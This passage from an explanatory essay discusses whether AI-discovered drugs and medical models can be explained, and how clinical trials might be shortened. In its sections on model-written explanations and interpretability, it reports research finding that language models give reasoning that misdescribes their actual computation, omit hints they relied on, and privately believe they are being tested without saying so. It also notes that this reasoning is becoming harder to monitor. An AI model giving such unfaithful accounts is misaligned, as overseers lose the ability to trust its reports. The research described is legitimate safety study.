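Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the cause is fibrosis, fine scarring spread through the heart muscle. Scar tissue doesn't conduct electricity, so many small scars could break up the electrical wave as it crosses the heart and blur the end of the signal. Among patients who had already had MRI scans, experts who didn't know the model's predictions found faint signs of scarring more often in those it rated at highest risk. The researchers call this explanation speculative, and cardiologists' reaction to it, according to the slides, was "meh". Confirming it would require samples of heart tissue, because scans often miss such fine scarring.

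Doctors can test whether using the model saves lives before they know the cause of the pattern it found. High-risk patients who already had defibrillators died suddenly 54% less often than expected, but their doctors had chosen them for the device, so they may have differed in other ways. A randomised trial could answer the question whether or not fibrosis is the right explanation. Shaywitz cites this work as an example of a pattern that could be useful while its cause remains uncertain.

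### Several explanations can fit the same data

Fibrosis fits the evidence, but another explanation might fit it equally well. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that this is normal when researchers look for mechanisms in observational data. On his definition, a question about a mechanism can be answered from the data only if every mechanism that fits the data and the stated assumptions gives the same answer, which is usually not the case.

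One of his examples is the old theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells did predict outbreaks, and cleaning up the filth often helped. Counting more such cases wouldn't have shown whether the air or something else in the filth was to blame. Showing that took new kinds of evidence that separated the smell from the germs. The explanation for enterololin is strong for the same reason, because the researchers changed the bacteria and saw what happened. Nobody has yet done anything comparable for the slurred heartbeat.

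There may also be no compact explanation inside a model to find. In a 2025 paper called "What Has a Foundation Model Found?", Keyon Vafa and colleagues, including Sendhil Mullainathan, who also worked on the ECG study, trained a network on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems. It became extremely good at predicting where a planet would go next. Newton's law of gravity explains all these orbits. It states that the force between two bodies is

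*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the network had learned this law, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict the forces.

The network predicted the forces badly. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) reproduces the comparison, in which the predicted forces look quite different from the true ones. Vafa and colleagues then used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short equation to fit a set of numbers. It produced a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one when they changed the sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned many rules of thumb that work for orbits instead of one law that also covers other problems.

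This shows only that the network didn't readily use Newton's law for a new task. It may still have contained some trace of the law. But the result is bad news for anyone who hopes to extract new laws of nature from accurate models, because an astronomer who didn't already know Newton's law could have mistaken one of the nonsensical equations for a discovery.

Pablo Lemos and colleagues did recover the law from a neural network in 2022. They trained it on 30 years of real movements in our solar system, then used symbolic regression to extract Newton's formula. The difference is that they had built some physics into the network, including the rule that two bodies pull on each other with equal and opposite force. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe similar successes with fluids and plasmas, where methods that favour short equations have produced new models that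 people can read. They also warn that explanations can be illusory and need to be tested themselves.

People who want an explanation later may therefore have to plan for it before training the model. That is easier in physics, where researchers know which rules to build in, than in the biology of migraine.

### Explanations that a model writes itself

Modern language models can write out their reasons, which often sound convincing. McCormick worries that this makes the problem of competing mechanisms worse, because a model can turn a set of possible explanations into one fluent story. Scientists also do this, but much more slowly.

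The explanation may also misdescribe how the model reached its answer. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, slipped hints about the right answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

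Those models are old now, and written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In medicine, Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) warns of "explanation theater", in which a program gives reasons that sound logical but aren't how it reached its decision. It also warns that each explanation may seem appropriate even though the program's decisions as a whole show an unexplained bias linked to patients' insurance or postcode. It offers no data on how often either happens.

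How much this matters depends on what needs explaining. Suppose a language model proposes that the migraine pill works by blocking a certain protein. The proposal could be right even if the model's account of how it got the idea is false, and a laboratory can test the proposal by removing the protein from cells or animals. The radiologists who did better with written reasoning could likewise check its claims against the scan. But if a hospital wants to know whether a program treats poor patients differently, a false account of the program's reasons is worse than having no account at all.

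### Explaining a whole network

Some researchers hoped to work out everything that happens inside models, so that they would not have to rely on what the models write. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued this for years. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted from trying to fully understand networks to work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the company urgently needed to know why its models sometimes misbehaved. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had already described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

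Anthropic is now putting more effort into translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. One copy of a model describes a snapshot of the internal activity in writing, and a second copy tries to rebuild the snapshot from that description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt snapshot as accurate as possible, so the description has to contain real information. The descriptions showed, for example, that a Claude model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so.

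However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a description could help the second copy with that even if it included false statements. The researchers therefore checked their main findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Some researchers still pursue the larger goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence that networks are tangled, and that people can now understand most individual units, or neurons, even in very large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give this some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they found that individual neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually worse than programs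 trained for the job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies that nobody outside the leading AI companies can tell whether the results hold for those companies' unpublished designs.

Even if Cammarata is right, labeling every neuron wouldn't explain why a model chose one molecule out of millions. That choice may depend on thousands of neurons acting together, and a list of their labels could be as hard to understand as the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof.

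### What has been explained so far

Researchers have had the most success explaining treatments when they could experiment quickly on whatever the treatment acts on. They had identified a mechanism for both halicin and enterololin by the time the discoveries were published, without needing to understand the AI. Nobody knows exactly why the neural network ranked halicin so highly or how DiffDock predicted that enterololin targets LolCDE.

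When an AI finds a pattern in medical records or scans, researchers have so far usually been able to explain only part of it. They can sometimes identify the signal, such as a slurred heartbeat or the length of a DNA fragment, but its cause is much harder to establish. They have made the least progress on models whose accuracy comes from a great many small rules, and these models may have no simpler explanation.

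These examples probably make explanation look easier than it is. A team that finds a drug's mechanism publishes it, but an unsuccessful search often produces no paper, so nobody knows how many attempts have failed.

The migraine pill would be hard to explain fully. Within a year, a laboratory might use a program like DiffDock and some gene editing to identify the protein the pill binds to. Doctors would then know which other organs contain that protein and might be at risk, which is much of what critics worried about safety want to know. Showing how blocking the protein prevents a migraine could take decades, as explaining how lithium works has, because animals can't describe a headache and researchers can't freely take samples from a living patient's brain. Optimists can therefore promise some understanding soon after the pill is prescribed, but not a full explanation.

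When a program is used in patient care, doctors rely on the model itself, so there is no separate molecule to study in the laboratory. Sometimes researchers can replace part of the model with a sign that doctors can check themselves, as Obermeyer's team began to do. Otherwise, a hospital that adopts an opaque program today has no good reason to expect that anyone will be able to explain it later.

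## Can trials be made faster without weakening what they show?

A drug now takes about ten years to go from its first human trial to approval. If AI designed the migraine pill in an afternoon, patients would still wait until about 2036. Optimists who expect AI to defeat most diseases within a decade therefore need much shorter trials. But they also cite those trials as the reason nobody has to explain how the pill works, and when a drug is unexplained, there is less other evidence to make up for weak trials.

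### Where the ten years go

Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports IQVIA's latest figures, in which the time from the start of Phase 1 to approval fell to 8.9 years in 2024, then rose to 10 years in 2025. The typical time to enrol a trial's patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. According to IQVIA (2026), this was mainly because so many trials now test cancer drugs, and those trials take longer to enrol.

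Companies also lose time between trials. IQVIA (2025) put these gaps at 17 months in total for a typical drug in 2024. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by three months in 2025. Adding medians from different sets of trials gives only a rough estimate of the time a drug spends in and between three trials.

| Part of the ten years | Rough length | What mostly determines it |
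|---|---|---|
| Enrolling patients | 4 years | How many patients the trials need and how easily hospitals can find them |
| Gaps between trials | 1½ years | Decisions, money and paperwork |
| Review by the FDA | 1 year, or 8 months with Priority Review | The agency's deadlines |
| Everything else, including treatment and follow-up | 3½ years | Largely the disease |

AI could help with the first three rows. Companies already use it to find suitable patients, prepare trial sites and handle data, and some are trying it on the gaps. Primack and Rychlewski quote the investor Bijan Salehizadeh, who fears that AI will speed up the statistics and the writing of FDA submissions but not the negotiations with hundreds of hospitals or the enrollment of their patients. The figures so far support his concern, since Roland sees an effect of AI on success rates but not on overall speed.

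Suppose AI halved enrolment time and cut both the gaps and the review by two thirds. The ten years would shrink to a little over six. That would be a large improvement without weakening the evidence, but most of the remaining time would be spent watching patients.

Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial will last about three years. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for only one year, but enrolling all 320 patients takes about two. If Insilico could enroll them all at once, it would have the result in late 2027. No software can shorten the year of treatment, because researchers can't tell whether the drug slows scarring until the patients on placebo have had time to get worse.

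### The FDA's pilot

In September 2026 the FDA launched a pilot to get drugs into their first human trial sooner. Companies need the agency's permission to start, and Nguyen notes in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing* that they take more than a year on average to get from their first FDA meeting to a final application. The pilot pairs companies with research institutions that help prepare the application, and the FDA reviews each part as it arrives instead of waiting for the full application.

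The company still has to do the same tests, so no evidence is lost. But most of the time saved comes before Phase 1, so it isn't part of the ten years. The FDA (2026) also wants to learn whether these partnerships speed up the first trial, which can take up to two years in the United States and is much faster in China and Australia.

### Stronger drugs and smaller trials

Amodei has an answer to the problem of slow trials. He argues that many trials are large and slow because the drugs barely work, and that AI will find drugs with much bigger effects, which are quicker to test. The statistics support him. To have a 90% chance of detecting a benefit at the usual standard, a trial needs roughly

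*n* ≈ 21σ²/δ²

patients in each group, where δ is the average benefit and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much patients differ. Suppose patients' monthly migraine days have a standard deviation of six. A pill that prevents two days a month needs about 189 patients in each group, while one that prevents six days needs only 21.

But a bigger benefit doesn't make harms easier to detect. If 21 people take the stronger pill and none has a serious reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 13%. Regulators therefore set a separate minimum for safety. Under a 1994 international guideline, companies should give a drug to about 1,500 people if it is meant to be taken for years for a condition that isn't life-threatening. At least 300 of them should take it for six months and 100 for a year. The migraine pill would have to meet that standard however well it worked.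 Regulators accept much less safety evidence for a drug against a fatal cancer, and Amodei's argument is much stronger there.

### Cheaper and simpler trials

Ruxandra Teslo, a biologist and writer, campaigns with the physician Willy Chertman for what they call "clinical trial abundance". They argue that data from people is the scarcest resource in medicine, so governments should make trials cheap enough to run far more of them. One model is Australia, where an ethics committee can clear most early trials without a full review by the national regulator. Drug companies partly agree that trials have become bloated. In *The Pulse*, a survey of 150 industry leaders by the contract research firm PPD, nearly three quarters of the companies that commission trials said their designs were more complicated than necessary.

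The best evidence that simple trials work is RECOVERY, the British trial that confirmed baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Doctors filled in a short online form for each patient, and the researchers relied largely on health service records to find out who had died. The trial began in March 2020. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%.

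RECOVERY was kept simple by collecting little data on minor side effects and using no placebo, so patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug. Neither omission mattered much because the outcome was death within 28 days, and simple trials suit outcomes that nobody can imagine or misreport. A migraine trial without a placebo would be close to worthless, because patients who know they have taken a promising new pill tend to report less pain.

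Requiring one trial instead of two saves less time than one might expect, because companies often run their two Phase 3 trials side by side, as Generate is doing with its asthma antibody. Dropping one then mainly saves money and frees patients to join trials of other drugs. Makary and Prasad wrote that "over-reliance on two trials no longer makes sense", as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports, but a second trial protects against lucky results, and an unexplained drug needs that protection most.

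### Adaptive designs

In an ordinary trial, researchers fix the plan at the start and look at the results at the end. An adaptive design lets them look at results during the trial and change the plan by rules they have set in advance. They might drop a dose that isn't working, stop once the benefit is clear, or run Phases 2 and 3 as one continuous trial, which removes a gap of many months between the phases.

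If researchers check a trial's results five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as the drug passes the usual test, a useless drug's chance of passing rises from 2.5% to about 7%. Statisticians can correct for this by demanding much stronger results at the early checks, so a well-planned adaptive trial is no more likely to pass a useless drug than a trial with a single check. RECOVERY was an adaptive trial that added promising treatments and dropped failed ones.

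A trial that stops early because the drug works also stops collecting evidence of harm. Rofecoxib's harm, for example, became apparent only in the second half of a three-year trial. A company can keep following its patients after announcing an early success, but once doctors offer the drug to the placebo group, there is no longer an untreated group to compare them with. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the benefit, because a trial is more likely to stop early when chance makes the results look better.

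### Validated biomarkers

A trial can also finish sooner if it measures a surrogate that changes before the patient's health does. Surrogates can be misleading, as they were for the heart rhythm drugs, so researchers try to validate them by checking, across many finished trials, whether the treatments that changed the surrogate most also helped patients most.

Researchers recently found a faster way to test treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Patients now live so long that a trial measuring survival can take most of a decade. Researchers pooled earlier trials and showed that patients did better on treatments that left no detectable cancer cells in the bone marrow. In April 2024, the FDA's outside advisers voted 12–0 to accept that measurement as grounds for accelerated approval. Companies can measure this after nine months or a year.

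A company that measures a validated biomarker instead of survival gives up direct evidence that patients live longer. How much this matters depends on how closely the new drug resembles those in the trials that validated the biomarker. A biomarker that has predicted survival for ten drugs will probably predict it for an eleventh that works the same way. But if nobody knows how the eleventh drug works, nobody can tell whether it is similar enough to the other ten. Using validated biomarkers to shorten trials is therefore safest for drugs people understand.

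### Simulated patients

Several companies now run trials on simulated patients before the real trials take place. According to a Reuters story retold in Enikos' *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη «δοκιμάζει» φάρμακα σε εικονικούς ασθενείς* (2026), in July 2026 the company BioinvestGPT simulated a trial of del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy. Its model predicted a benefit too small to be statistically significant. The real trial failed in September, and Novartis lost about $30 billion in market value.

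One correct prediction is weak evidence when about half of Phase 3 trials fail anyway. If the company published 20 such predictions in advance and got 16 right, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since guessing by coin flip would do that well less than 1% of the time. BioinvestGPT and its rivals present the method as a way to screen drugs, not to replace human trials. If it is used that way, patients lose evidence only about the good drugs it wrongly rejects.

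A more modest technique uses simulation within a real trial. A model predicts how each participant would do on placebo, and statisticians adjust for that prediction when they compare the groups. If the predictions have a correlation of *r* with the real outcomes, the trial needs only 1 − *r*² times as many patients, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by a quarter. Patients are still assigned to the drug at random, so a bad model wastes effort but doesn't create a false benefit. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, accepted a method of this kind from the company Unlearn.

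Replacing the placebo group with simulated patients is much riskier, because any error in the model then looks like an effect of the drug. Simulating the treated group is riskier still, because a model can predict the migraine pill's effects only from knowledge of how the pill acts or data on similar drugs, and we may have neither for an unexplained pill.

### What regulators ask of the AI

Regulators want to know more about a model once its output becomes part of the evidence. The FDA set out its approach in a January 2025 draft, which Roland still described as a draft in May 2026. The draft doesn't cover AI used to discover drugs, so nobody has to explain why a model picked the migraine pill. For AI that supports a claim about safety or benefit, the company first states what question the model is used to answer and how. The company then judges the risk from how much the decision depends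 on the model and how bad a mistake would be.

In one of the draft's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model decides which trial patients can safely go home after a dose. That counts as high risk because a mistake could kill someone and the decision rests on the model. The company would have to give the FDA a detailed account of the training data, the model's design and its performance on separate data. It wouldn't have to show why the model sent a particular patient home. The FDA is asking for transparency about how people built and tested the model, which is close to the Validation View.

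The EMA goes further in a paper it adopted in 2024. It also treats discovery as low risk, but it prefers models that people can interpret, and accepts a black box if the developer shows that interpretable models perform worse or less reliably. This is a compromise between London, who would put accuracy first, and Rudin, who wants interpretable models wherever they perform as well. For a trial that will decide whether a drug goes on sale, the agency also expects the company to freeze the model before looking at the results, so that it can't adjust the model until the drug passes.

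These rules cover models that help test a drug, and they make sense even for people who think the drug itself needs no explanation. It is reasonable to take a chance on a drug nobody understands if everyone can inspect how it was tested. If the testing method is opaque too, the optimists' argument loses its independent check.

### When a mechanism stands in for a trial

In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby known as K.J. with a gene-editing therapy that scientists had made for his mutation in about six months. His genetic disease stopped his liver from clearing ammonia, which can damage the brain and kill. After treatment, he could eat more protein and needed less medicine. A randomised trial was impossible because nobody else was known to need that exact therapy.

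That November, Prasad and Makary used the case to propose what they called the plausible mechanism pathway. Ropes & Gray (2025) list its five conditions:

- Scientists have identified the specific molecular or cellular fault that causes the disease.
- The therapy acts on that fault or something very close to it, and not on its distant effects.
- Doctors know how the disease normally progresses without treatment.
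- Tests confirm that the therapy reached or edited its target.
- Patients improve in a lasting way that fits the biology.

The FDA's draft guidance of February 2026 keeps these conditions but calls them a framework. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* stresses that the framework doesn't create a new route to approval. Companies must still meet the ordinary legal standard, though one well-controlled study with confirmatory evidence may be enough. They will probably also have to run more studies after approval.

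A second draft, the FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), followed in October. It deals with therapies that differ only in which mutation they correct. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants* explains that a company could agree on limits with the FDA in advance, then add new versions within those limits without a clinical trial of each. The company would still have to test every version for unintended edits to the patient's DNA. Comments closed on November 27, and neither draft was final at the end of that month.

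The framework reverses the optimists' argument by relying on mechanism. A randomised trial can show that a treatment works without a known mechanism because it has a comparison group, but a trial with one patient has none. Doctors have to infer what would have happened without treatment from the usual course of the disease, and they need the mechanism to argue that the therapy caused the improvement. Witcher, in *Does The FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway Revolutionize The Way All Risks Are Analyzed?*, calls the framework the first regulatory guidance to shift the main source of information from data to mechanism.

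The earlier arithmetic shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose the biology is so clear that a therapy has a 90% chance of working before anyone takes it, and the improvement doctors see is four times as likely if the therapy works as if it doesn't. Seeing that improvement raises the odds that it works from 9:1 to 36:1, a probability of 97%. An unexplained pill that starts at 10% reaches only 80% after passing a full randomised trial. But the result depends heavily on the initial 90%, and doctors have often been that confident in a mechanism and been wrong.

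Confidence is better justified when a single faulty gene causes the disease and a test can confirm that the therapy corrected it. The danger is that the pathway will be extended to diseases that don't meet these conditions. Prasad and Makary wrote that it would also be open to common diseases with few good treatments, and that they saw no reason its principles wouldn't extend to other drugs in time. For depression or Alzheimer's disease, nobody can point to one fault and show that a pill has fixed it. Those diseases also have enough patients for a randomised trial, so there is no good excuse for skipping one.

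The migraine pill would not meet the first condition. If regulators continue in this direction, AI-designed therapies with a well-understood target could reach patients with very little clinical evidence, while unexplained ones would still need large trials. Companies would then have a strong commercial reason to look for explanations.

### How accelerated approvals turned out

Since 1992, when AIDS patients were dying while they waited for trials to finish, the United States has let some drugs onto the market before their evidence was complete. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and the company must confirm the benefit afterwards. This worked very well for HIV drugs. Imatinib, which was also approved this way, turned out to be one of the best cancer drugs.

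Most have a less impressive record. In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff studied 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved in this way from 2013 to 2017. More than five years later, confirmatory trials had shown that 20 (43%) helped patients live longer or better. Companies had withdrawn ten, seven were still awaiting a decision, and the FDA had converted the other 29 to full approval. At least nine of those 29 therefore got full approval without proof of a longer or better life, often because the drug had delayed tumour growth.

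Optimists can point to an earlier FDA study of 93 accelerated cancer approvals, which found that companies had confirmed a benefit for 55%, by the agency's looser standard, typically after 3.4 years. Patients with few other options got those drugs years sooner. But other patients took drugs that had serious side effects and may not have helped them, and nobody knew at the time which group a patient was in.

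Confirmation can also come very late. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. Results from the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women came out in 2019 and showed that the drug made no difference. It stayed on sale until 2023. Enrolment is hard once a drug is on the market, because few patients will risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which is probably the most useful reform of the system so far.

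### Whether surveillance can fill the gap

If trials get shorter, more of the evidence about harm will have to come from patients in everyday care. This works for some harms. Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine went from the start of its large trial to emergency use in under five months, and about 22,000 people in the trial received it. That was too few to reveal that the vaccine sometimes inflames the heart, as it did in roughly one in 10,000 boys aged 16 and 17 after the second dose. Monitoring in Israel and the United States detected this within about six months of the vaccine's launch. Doctors noticed the connection because the inflammation is otherwise rare in healthy teenagers and usually began within days of the injection.

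Rofecoxib caused a modest increase in heart attacks, which are already common. A longer trial is better than surveillance at detecting this kind of harm, so surveillance is a poor substitute for one.

Using patients' records to confirm a benefit is harder still, because people who choose a treatment differ from those who don't. In the 1990s, such studies suggested that hormone therapy after the menopause protected women's hearts. In 2002, a large randomised trial found 29% more heart disease among women taking a common combination of hormones. Methods have improved since. In 2023, Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues used insurance records to imitate 32 randomised trials, and their results correlated with the real ones at 0.82. The correlation was 0.93 for the trials whose designs they could copy closely, but those were only half of the total. They also already knew which drugs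 and outcomes to compare.

Health services could get better evidence by continuing to randomise patients after approval. Suppose the migraine pill raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.3%. A trial would need about 26,500 people in each of two groups to have a 90% chance of detecting that, far too many for the budget of an ordinary Phase 3 trial. A simple trial that took its results from health records could enrol enough people, and RECOVERY eventually enrolled nearly as many as the two groups combined. Patients who joined would have to accept a one in two chance of going without the new pill for a year, so a health service would probably have to start the trial while supplies were still limited.
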